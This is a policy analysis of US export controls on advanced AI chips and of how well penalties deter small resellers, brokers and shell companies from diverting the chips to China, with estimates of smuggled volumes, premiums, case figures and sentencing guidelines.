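# Deterring small firms and individuals from smuggling export-controlled AI chips

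## The export rules, the supply chain and the small actors in it

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, and the restrictions fall most heavily on China. A controlled AI chip is one of these processors, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence for export to certain destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is also the basis for most of the penalties. Most of the chips that smugglers want come from Nvidia, an American company.

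AI chip smugglers usually buy the hardware from a lawful seller rather than steal it, then move it to a buyer or country that the rules forbid, which is called diversion. The goods often pass through a third country on the way (transshipment). A few of the alleged schemes involve large companies or their staff, but many others involve small resellers, brokers working alone, and shell companies, which are registered companies that have little or no real business or assets and buy chips for someone else. A fine that would worry a large manufacturer may have little effect on a company with no money, so deterring small actors is a separate problem.

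### What the rules cover

Controls on the chips themselves began on 7 October 2022. Earlier measures had applied to chipmaking equipment and particular companies such as Huawei. The 2022 rule covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it to cover chips Nvidia had designed that fell just under the first rule's limits.

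Since 17 November 2023, the 2023 rule has also required exporters to have a licence to supply any firm headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are going to that firm's data centre elsewhere. Later changes left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

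After 2023, the United States both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market. The United States lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

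On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that the US government takes a 25 percent cut. The decision became law through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant could show good reason for approval. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit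 length of each operation. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not.

For small firms and individuals, the conditions matter more than the limits. An applicant has to certify how many units of the product have gone to customers in the United States, that shipments to China will stay at or below half that number, and that exports will not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. Nvidia can meet these requirements, but a five-person reseller almost certainly can't. The case-by-case policy also covers only exports from the United States, so an application to send China an H200 that is already in a third country still faces the presumption of denial. In practice, the policy gives the kind of person who diverts chips no lawful way to sell them to China, although the manufacturer's lawful sales may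 reduce what that person can charge.

Licensed exports have also been small so far. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The following month China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US licences allow each company up to 100,000 units, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

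Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad from chips it could not lawfully buy, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Under the latest rule, which took effect that day, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies with headquarters in China or the other embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for five countries that BIS regards as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore. In July, another rule from BIS (2026) gave the government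 of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence.

At the end of 2026, a Chinese buyer can lawfully get H200-class chips if both governments agree, and can rent a limited amount of computing power abroad. Chinese buyers can still almost never get Blackwell chips lawfully, so smugglers have reason to concentrate on those. Smugglers could also gain some customers because of the tighter rental rule.

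### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips and contract manufacturers produce them. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus then build the chips into servers. These server makers sell directly to large customers, including cloud companies that rent out computing power, and to distributors. The distributors supply resellers, who sell to almost anyone with a plausible order, so a server can pass through several companies after it leaves the manufacturer.

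*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main routes out of this chain. In the first, smugglers set up shell companies, buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers in various third countries, and re-export them. In the second, they set up a real cloud company as a front, buy much larger quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of them. Small buyers use the first route, several sales away from Nvidia, where an order for a few servers looks like many other orders.

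Large orders attract attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks the world's computing power, describes a broker calling himself William who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Someone buying a few dozen chips at a time may never be inspected, but he earns less per deal and has to make more deals, each of which is another chance for something to go wrong.

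Once the chips reach China, other small traders sell them. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online in July 2024, many with dozens in stock, and a month later the *New York Times* counted nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* describes hundreds of traders and suppliers finding each other through social media groups, and quotes a distributor as saying, "It's like a seafood market." Selling these chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. American deterrence therefore has to work mostly on the people who buy the chips and ship them to China, because they are the ones with assets, families or travel plans in places where US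 authorities or their partners can act.

### Who the small actors are

The shell company is the named buyer on the invoice. Its owner may be the scheme's organiser or someone paid to sign papers. Most of the Chinese sellers whose interviews CNAS reviewed confirmed that they use shell companies overseas and work with several distributors at once, so losing any one shell does them little harm.

A licensed reseller is a real business with a trading history and, often, a manufacturer's permission to sell its products. That standing makes the reseller useful to a smuggler. Unlike everyone else in the group, the reseller can also lose that standing.

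Brokers match buyers with sellers and may never own or touch a chip. They show most clearly that a small actor can handle a large shipment. William's order was for 2,400 H100s. Another broker in Epoch's list, "Mike", allegedly handled 4,800 chips worth $180 million or more. Neither would have needed nearly that much money of his own if the customer was paying.

Freight handlers book the transport and file the customs paperwork. Some are accomplices, and others have accepted a false description of the goods, a tactic that the sellers in the CNAS material call routine. Smugglers also need people for manual work, such as preparing servers to mislead inspectors. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told Congress that smugglers have done this when they knew a visit was coming, citing an investigation by the news site The Information (*Written Testimony*). Hired workers can do such work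 without knowing who the customer is or what the law requires.

A large server maker has more to lose than any of these people. It has assets that a court can seize, and sales worth billions that depend on Nvidia continuing to supply it and on BIS continuing to let it export. It also hopes to be in business in ten years, so even an unproven accusation is damaging. A shell company has none of this to protect. It is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the fine or damages that the law imposes, and its owner can register another one under a new name. A broker's reputation matters mainly among customers who want banned chips, and trouble with US regulators may not damage it there. For a small trader, a single diverted order could also bring in more than years of honest business, so the threat of losing that business is a weak deterrent.

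In one respect, a broker or reseller has more to lose than a large firm, because they personally risk prison. A company cannot be imprisoned, and a large firm's shareholders pay its fines.

### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. Since then, two research groups have published estimates and the methods they used.

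CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers modeled the two routes described above by assigning a range of plausible values to each uncertain input (the number of front companies, the size of their orders) and running a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. The estimate extrapolates from known cases. As a separate check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

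Epoch AI covers a longer period and counts in H100-equivalents, which measure the computing power of different chips relative to an H100. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 counts as more than two. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely.

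Epoch estimates this number from both diversion and resale, since every smuggled chip must first leave the lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China. To estimate diversion, it adds up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected cases, assuming that about 25 percent of diverted computing power has been detected. This gives a median of 530,000. To estimate resale, it multiplies the number of vendors in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. This gives 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

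The 25 percent detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. Epoch borrowed it from research on other offences, chiefly tax evasion, with a rate of about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, with about 33 percent. Its main text allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, though a note gives the upper end as 60. The publicly known cases would be most of the smuggling if the true rate is 80 percent, but only a tenth of it if the rate is 10 percent, and Epoch says the evidence cannot settle which is right.

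Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure, but Epoch built its resale model on the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't prove smuggling, since trade records can disagree for other reasons, but it makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

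### How much of it is the work of small actors

Epoch's list of smuggling cases is the best public evidence on this, but it is lopsided. The figures below are allegations unless a court has settled the matter. The Hao Global figure comes from a plea agreement.

| Alleged actor | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
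| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike" (broker) | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William" (broker) | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 |
| College student | 6 | 2 |

The top two rows hold about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 percent. In the first, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a pass-through company. The second is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could later account for about 86,000. The other cases, which range from a firm with a $250 million order to a student with six chips, make up the rest.

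The ten smaller cases probably account for more than a tenth of the total. Under Epoch's model, it is possible that only half of the Supermicro servers and none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. If so, the other ten cases would make up nearly 30 percent of the total. The list must also be missing many brokers. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, and according to Allen, each had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At most a few of the cases in Epoch's table are that large.

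Epoch's median estimate exceeds the alleged total by almost 380,000 H100-equivalents, a difference that would consist of unreported smuggling. If small operators moved all of those chips, their share of all smuggling would be around 60 percent. If they have the same share of unreported smuggling as of reported smuggling, it would be nearer 10 percent. A company that buys tens of thousands of chips leaves records that investigators can find years later, which suggests that small schemes stay hidden more often. But it would take a great many small schemes to account for a difference of that size.

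The large cases can also involve small actors. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that most of the servers went on to China through a network of third-party brokers. Catching or deterring those brokers would have interfered with a multibillion-dollar scheme, even though the table lists its volume under a large company's name. Small actors might therefore handle a very large share of smuggled chips while organising the smuggling of only a modest share themselves. Public evidence isn't sufficient to estimate the share they handle.

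### Three quantities

Whether smuggling is worthwhile for each of these people depends on three things. The first is the gain, which is what the person keeps after costs. It comes from the price premium, which is how much more a forbidden buyer pays than the lawful price for the same hardware. The participants divide this premium very unequally, and an organiser may take most of it while a packer gets a day's pay.

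The second is the penalty, meaning the loss the person would actually suffer. That includes prison, fines, lost business and forfeiture, which is the legal taking of goods or money used in a crime or gained from it. A $10 million fine on someone with $50,000 costs them only $50,000.

The third is the detection probability, the chance that a violation is discovered and leads to a sanction. It can refer to one shipment or to a whole scheme, and the two can differ widely for someone who ships every month. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by this probability. For a person who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the crime is worth committing when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Epoch's 25 percent is the share of smuggled computing power that has become publicly known, so it cannot simply be used as the detection probability. Several of the brokers on Epoch's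 list became known by talking to a journalist.

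## Estimating the gain from a diverted shipment

News reports usually describe a smuggling case by the value of the chips or the money that changed hands, not by what the smugglers earned. When prosecutors charged four people over exports by Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa, Florida, FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that they "made nearly $4 million". Customers in China had sent about that much, but the group had to buy chips with it. In the Hao Global case, CyberScoop gives $160 million as the value of the chips the company sold to Chinese businesses, while The Wire China gives the same figure as the price its owner initially agreed to pay Lenovo for them, which would leave him no profit if both figures were right.

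### From turnover to profit

A better estimate starts with the price premium on each chip, multiplies it by the number of chips, and then takes off the costs. Suppose a smuggler buys *n* chips at the lawful price *p*, sells them at a higher price *b*, spends *c* on everything else, and loses a fraction *q* of shipments on the way. The average gain per shipment is then:

gain = (1 − *q*) × *n* × *b* − *n* × *p* − *c*

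Most components of *c* are cheap. According to CNAS, anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Large orders need more preparation: the broker known as William also rented data centre space in Malaysia for his customer. Freight and paperwork still cost little compared with chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, but lost shipments can cost far more than all these expenses combined.

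Suppose a smuggler buys 100 chips at $23,000 each, sells them for 20 percent more, and has $60,000 of other costs. If every shipment arrives, he makes $400,000 on sales of $2.76 million. If he loses one shipment in ten, his average gain drops to $124,000, and if he loses about one in seven, it drops to zero. If he can sell the chips for five times the lawful price, however, he can lose nearly four shipments in five and still break even on average. So seizures alone may ruin a smuggler when the premium is small but hardly matter when it is large. This calculation leaves out fines and prison sentences, and it applies only to a smuggler who buys the chips with his own money, which many small actors don't.

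### What the chips have sold for

In 2023, journalists mostly found sales of tens of chips at a time, usually A100s. CNAS points out that some of those chips could have reached China before the ban, in which case their price included no payment for smuggling.

By 2024 the orders were much larger, and William's came to $50,000 per H100. The best evidence of a lawful price is Hao Global's purchase from Lenovo, which Lenovo believed was an ordinary domestic sale. The Wire China, citing the owner's plea agreement, reports that he agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s for around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. The gap between the two prices, well over 100 percent, probably far overstates the premium, because William's order was for complete servers, which also contain processors, memory and networking equipment, and the two deals may have been months apart.

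CNAS compared the cases that journalists had uncovered and concluded that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought lawfully in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that profits from just three reported cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire enforcement budget of $55 million. CNAS values two large orders at $120 million and $103 million. If the three cases were all about that size, the smugglers must have kept at least a sixth of the order value as profit. Elsewhere in the paper, CNAS puts the profits at more than double the budget, which would be about a third of the order value. A premium somewhere between 10 and 50 percent seems a reasonable but rough guess for 2024.

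Prices rose steeply in 2026. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. The same day, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reported that black-market prices for Blackwell hardware had doubled. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the largest premium. Servers with the B300, a Blackwell chip, were on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000.

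| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Lawful US price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100, in servers | $50,000 per chip | Not much lower, according to CNAS | Journalists' interviews with smugglers |
| 2024–25 | H100 and H200 | – | About $23,000 per chip | Plea agreement, reported by The Wire China |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to $82,000 | – | Market prices, reported by James |
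| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | About $570,000 to $680,000 | Sellers' offers, reported by Ferreira |

The 2026 figures are the top of the range, and a seller's offer may not lead to a sale at that price. The figures are also prices at the end of the supply chain. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a B300 server for $3.4 million may have paid much less to the person who got it out of the United States or Malaysia.

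Part of the increase also pays for higher costs. James links the June prices to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Traders interviewed for TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) said sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025 and have since redirected more. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia chip smuggling migrates to Europe and RTX 5090 rises 150%*, the new routes carry fewer processors and require someone to assemble the servers locally. The price of each chip therefore has to cover more work than when complete servers were shipped in bulk.

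A successful crackdown reduces the number of chips that get through, which raises the price and increases the reward for anyone still shipping. The crackdown isn't pointless, since fewer chips arrive, but it gives the remaining smugglers more reason to continue and outsiders more reason to try. We would normally expect newcomers to compete away a fivefold markup, especially when a shell company costs so little. If the markup lasts, something is keeping them out. It could be fear of prison, or it could be that small buyers can't get Blackwell servers in the first place. We can't tell which from the price alone.

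### The Janford Realtor case

The Janford case is one of the few in which court papers give figures for the money that came in and some of the money that went out. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford, which never did any real estate business, and that they and Jing Chen found customers in China and then ordered chips. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied some of the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The indictment does not name that company, but Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, traced Raymond to a firm called Bitworks through his LinkedIn profile.

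The group allegedly exported 400 A100s in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. In December 2026, a Tampa man who had used the fake real estate office pleaded guilty to export violations, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026). His plea does not prove the charges against anyone else.

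According to the indictment, the conspirators received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Peters, citing the same document in *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*, reported that Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million. The difference is about $1.9 million, nearly half of the money received, but it almost certainly isn't Janford's profit.

Janford did not receive all of the $3.89 million. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* (Brodkin, 2025) describes transfers from two Chinese companies to both Janford and the Alabama company. The indictment lists nine transfers, ranging from $237,248 to $1,150,000. Money sent directly to the supplier was not part of Janford's gain. Raymond was also not the only supplier. Gerut reports that the group bought chips from another unnamed US company, and the sum does not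 include the amount that company received. This is consistent with the charges, since prosecutors accuse Ho of four export violations but Raymond of only two.

The stopped shipments make the calculation harder still, because the Chinese customers may have paid for some of those goods. At Lenovo's price of about $23,000 per chip, the 50 H200s would have cost around $1.15 million, which matches the largest of the nine transfers, though this may well be a coincidence. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, as AI servers typically do, those would have cost another $1.8 million or so. If the customers paid in full for both, less than $1 million of the transfers would have been for the 400 A100s, or about $2,300 each. If they paid nothing for the stopped goods, the A100s could have brought in as much as $9,700 each.

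That range is too wide to infer a margin from the published figures. Calculating one would require matching every supplier's invoices for each shipment to the customer's payment. If the margin were 20 percent on the whole $3.89 million, the gain would be $778,000. Four people sharing that equally would each get less than $200,000 over a scheme that allegedly lasted two years, which is a lot of money for most people but far less than the $4 million in the news reports.

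### Who keeps the profit

The four probably did not split the gain equally. According to Brodkin, prosecutors allege that the four paid each other "kickbacks" or commissions on the sale and export of the chips, but he gives no percentages. Without those, each share can only be estimated from how that kind of participant earns money.

A reseller earns the difference between what he pays for the hardware and what he charges. If Raymond's company made 10 percent on the $2 million it received from Janford, that would be $200,000 before its own expenses. A reseller could earn much of this margin on lawful sales too, so his gain from smuggling is only the profit on orders he would not otherwise have had, or the extra that some customers will pay. When chips are scarce and he could sell every server to lawful customers at the same price, that gain might be close to zero.

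A broker can earn a lot from a small percentage of a large order. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), GamersNexus found middlemen in Asia who made their living by connecting buyers and suppliers. One percent of William's $120 million order would be $1.2 million, more than the entire Janford group would have made in the example above.

Freight handlers and hired workers probably get a fee for the job, which need not rise with the price of a B300. Their gain may be so small that even a modest risk of prosecution would outweigh it, if they know about the risk. The same could be true of a shell company owner who only signs papers for somebody else.

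Dealers in China set the final price and hold the stock, so they may take a large share of the premium that Ferreira reported. If they do, the exporters' gain has risen much less than street prices suggest. But an exporter who can deliver Blackwell servers has few competitors and should be able to bargain for a good part of the increase. It would be safer to treat the street premium as a ceiling on what everyone in the chain can earn together, and to assume that any one small actor outside China earns a fraction of it.

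### Payment in advance

The Janford group allegedly found customers before it bought the chips with money wired from China. Hao Global also received more than $50 million from China to help fund its scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

In the earlier example, the smuggler needed $2.36 million of his own money before he could ship anything, and would lose all of it if officials seized the goods. If the customer instead pays in advance and bears the loss, the smuggler needs almost no capital. He makes $400,000 whether or not the chips arrive, so *q* drops out of the formula. A person with modest savings can then handle orders worth many times what he owns, limited mainly by how much customers trust him.

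Prepayment also weakens seizure as a deterrent. The US government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s in the Janford case, and if a Chinese customer had already paid for them, the customer bears the loss. The broker might have to give a refund or lose future business, but a customer can hardly sue in an American court over an illegal export. For a small actor financed this way, nearly all of the deterrence has to come from the consequences he faces personally.

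A dishonest broker could keep a customer's money without delivering, so customers would presumably rather pay a deposit and send the rest on delivery, at least until they know the broker well. A broker paid this way has to put up some of the purchase price himself and could lose that money if the shipment fails. It is unclear from the reports whether Janford's nine transfers were instalments of this sort or payments for separate orders.

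Money sent from China also leaves bank records. Prosecutors charged Ho with nine counts of money laundering, and the indictment lists nine transfers. Prepayment spares a smuggler from risking his own savings, but it creates at least some bank records that he would otherwise have avoided.

### Would lawful sales shrink the gain?

The premium exists because Chinese buyers can't get the chips lawfully, so one possible remedy is to let them. People who favour licensed H200 sales expect them to undercut smugglers. A Chinese company that can order H200s from Nvidia has no reason to pay a broker much more than Nvidia charges. It has some reason to pay less, since Nvidia told Peters that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The US government takes a 25 percent cut of licensed sales, so if Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same revenue per chip, Chinese buyers would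 pay about a third more for H200s than American buyers do. Smugglers could then charge a premium of up to about a third, far below what they can get for a B300.

This only works if anyone who wants an H200 can buy one, and so far very few can. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent don't help a firm that wants 200 or 300 chips from a dealer in Shenzhen.

Opponents argue that smugglers and their customers would move to whatever is still banned. The price gap does give them a strong incentive. At the prices Ferreira reported, a single B300 server sells for about $2.7–2.8 million more in China than in the US. A smuggler who lost his H200 business but could get even a few Blackwell servers would probably be better off. Cheap H200s would lower Blackwell prices somewhat, because a buyer can often do the same work with a larger number of weaker chips, but it would take a lot of H200s to close a gap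 of that size.

The evidence since December 2025 favours the opponents, though not by as much as the price rises suggest. Hardly any licensed H200s had been exported when A100 prices tripled in June 2026, so that rise can't count against the policy. It may even support the policy, because buyers were bidding up five-year-old chips and, according to James, repurposing gaming cards for AI work. Radar Digital reports that the price of one such card, the RTX 5090, rose by 150 percent in five months. People who pay these prices for old or makeshift hardware would presumably be glad to have H200s, so lawful sales could take a good deal of demand away from smugglers. The November price for B300s is better evidence for the opponents, since it was still five to six times the US price about three months after China approved the first H200 deliveries.

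Criminal cases are limited evidence of whether smuggling remains profitable. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Burnham, an analyst writing in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), counted six men charged within three weeks. In October the head of a California technology company was arrested over an alleged $300 million in servers, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026). But charges often come long after the conduct, and a run of new cases may mean only that prosecutors are working harder. It is more informative that traders told TechSpot they were expanding the European route, because they wouldn't do so if they expected the business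 to disappear.

Licensed sales would probably cut the premium on H200s and older chips if small Chinese companies could also buy the licensed chips. They would have much less effect on the premium for Blackwell chips, which is where smugglers now make their money. Tracking the street prices of H200s and B300s as licensed deliveries grow would test this. If H200s get cheaper and B300s don't, smugglers will have lost the H200 market, but those who can obtain Blackwell servers will have lost very little income.

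## Estimating the penalty in law and in practice

When US prosecutors announce a chip-smuggling case, they usually state the maximum prison term, which is 20 years for the main export charge. Actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

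Both figures are poor forecasts of the next defendant's sentence, because judges almost never give a first offender the maximum and a single short sentence may be unusual. A better method is to start from the rules judges use to choose a sentence, then compare the result with the sentences they have given in similar export cases.

### What the law allows

Small smugglers typically face some mix of four criminal charges. BIS can also fine them itself, without a criminal trial.

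| Violation | What the government must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the export rules (ECRA) | The person wilfully exported without a licence, or wilfully attempted or conspired to | 20 years and $1 million |
| Smuggling goods out of the US | The person knowingly sent goods abroad contrary to law, or handled them knowing that someone would | 10 years |
| International money laundering | The person moved money into or out of the US to promote a listed crime, such as smuggling | 20 years |
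| False export filing | The person knowingly filed false export information, or knowingly failed to file | 5 years |
| BIS civil penalty | A violation took place | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

BIS set the $374,474 figure in its January 2025 inflation adjustment. Hao Global agreed to pay Lenovo $23,000 per chip. At that price, twice the value of a shipment exceeds $374,474 once it contains nine chips, so for most shipments the limit is twice the value. In criminal cases, federal law similarly lets judges fine any felon up to twice the gain from the crime.

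To prove wilfulness, prosecutors have to show that the person knew the conduct was illegal, but not that he knew which regulation he was breaking. The Supreme Court read similar wording that way in *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 firearms case, and lower courts have followed it in export cases. A broker who has discussed how to get around the licence requirement can hardly claim ignorance, but a freight handler who believed a false description of the goods may have committed no crime. Courts have generally required knowledge of illegality for smuggling too, so that charge isn't much easier to prove despite its lower maximum penalty. BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge to impose a civil penalty, so it can fine people whom prosecutors could not convict.

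The money laundering charge can apply even to lawfully earned money. If a company in China wires money to a broker in Florida to pay for an illegal export, the transfer itself can be the offence. Advance payment from China therefore exposes a smuggler to a second charge with a 20-year maximum. Each transfer can also be a separate count. Hon Ning Ho's nine laundering counts in the Tampa case have a combined maximum of 180 years, but that total has almost no bearing on the sentence he would get if convicted.

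Prosecutors have considerable freedom in choosing the charge. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and the Department of Justice gave his maximum sentence as 10 years. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) gives a maximum of five years for the unlawful export charge, the same as for a false filing. Benlin Yuan, whom prosecutors accuse of helping the same network, faces up to 20 years because they charged him under ECRA.

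### The ALX Solutions case

The case against the founders of ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, is a good example of the evidence prosecutors use to show wilfulness. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, founded the company shortly after the 2022 licence requirement began, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. In an August 2025 complaint, prosecutors accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The only charge in the complaint is an ECRA violation.

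Much of the evidence against ALX is that the companies receiving its goods were not the ones paying for them. ALX allegedly sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which paid it. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. In December 2024 it allegedly shipped controlled chips under a false label.

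A defendant could try to explain all of this as sloppy bookkeeping or a customer's unusual payment arrangements. The messages that investigators say they found after searching the office and seizing both defendants' phones would be harder to explain. In them, Geng and Yang allegedly discussed sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. If prosecutors have described them accurately, the messages are direct evidence, which shipping records alone can rarely provide, that the two knew the exports were illegal.

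The sentence of a year and a day may well come from this case, since the US Attorney's Office, the charge and the description of the defendant all fit. But the match is unconfirmed, so it would be a mistake to treat that sentence as typical for exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

### How a judge reaches a sentence

The US Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that convert the offence and the offender's criminal record into a sentencing range, in months. Judges must calculate the range, but since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* they have been free to sentence above or below it.

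Section 2M5.1 of the manual covers evading export controls. The edition in force when the Los Angeles judge passed sentence took effect in November 2025. It sets the base offence level at 26 if the offender evaded national security controls and at 14 in most other cases. A guilty plea normally takes off two levels, or three if it comes early and the level is at least 16. Most people with no criminal record get another two off, but organisers and managers of a scheme do not.

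| Step, for a first offender | National security controls | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Base offence level | 26 | 14 |
| Early guilty plea | −3 | −2 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 21 | 10 |
| Guideline range | 37–46 months | 6–12 months |

If the same person went to trial and lost, the ranges would be 51–63 months and 10–16 months. At level 10, a judge can follow the guidelines without imposing prison time by combining probation with home detention.

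The base level affects the sentence more than whether the defendant pleads guilty or goes to trial, and which level applies to AI chips is open to argument. BIS's regulations give "regional stability" as the main formal reason for controlling these chips and list "national security" as a separate category, so a defence lawyer can argue that level 14 applies. Prosecutors can reply that BIS justified the 2022 rule on national security grounds, and that the guideline depends on a control's purpose rather than its label. The prosecutors probably have the better argument, since it would be odd to treat the decade's most prominent national security export control as something else. But a defendant has a lot to gain from trying, because winning the point would cut the bottom of the sentencing range from about three years to six months.

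The value of the goods has no effect on the offence level. The commentary to the guideline lets a judge consider the volume of trade when choosing a sentence, but someone who ships six chips starts at the same level as someone who ships 6,000. For fraud, by contrast, a loss of more than $3.5 million adds 18 levels under the same edition. This weakens deterrence, because a smuggler who has already made one shipment adds little to his likely sentence by making ten more.

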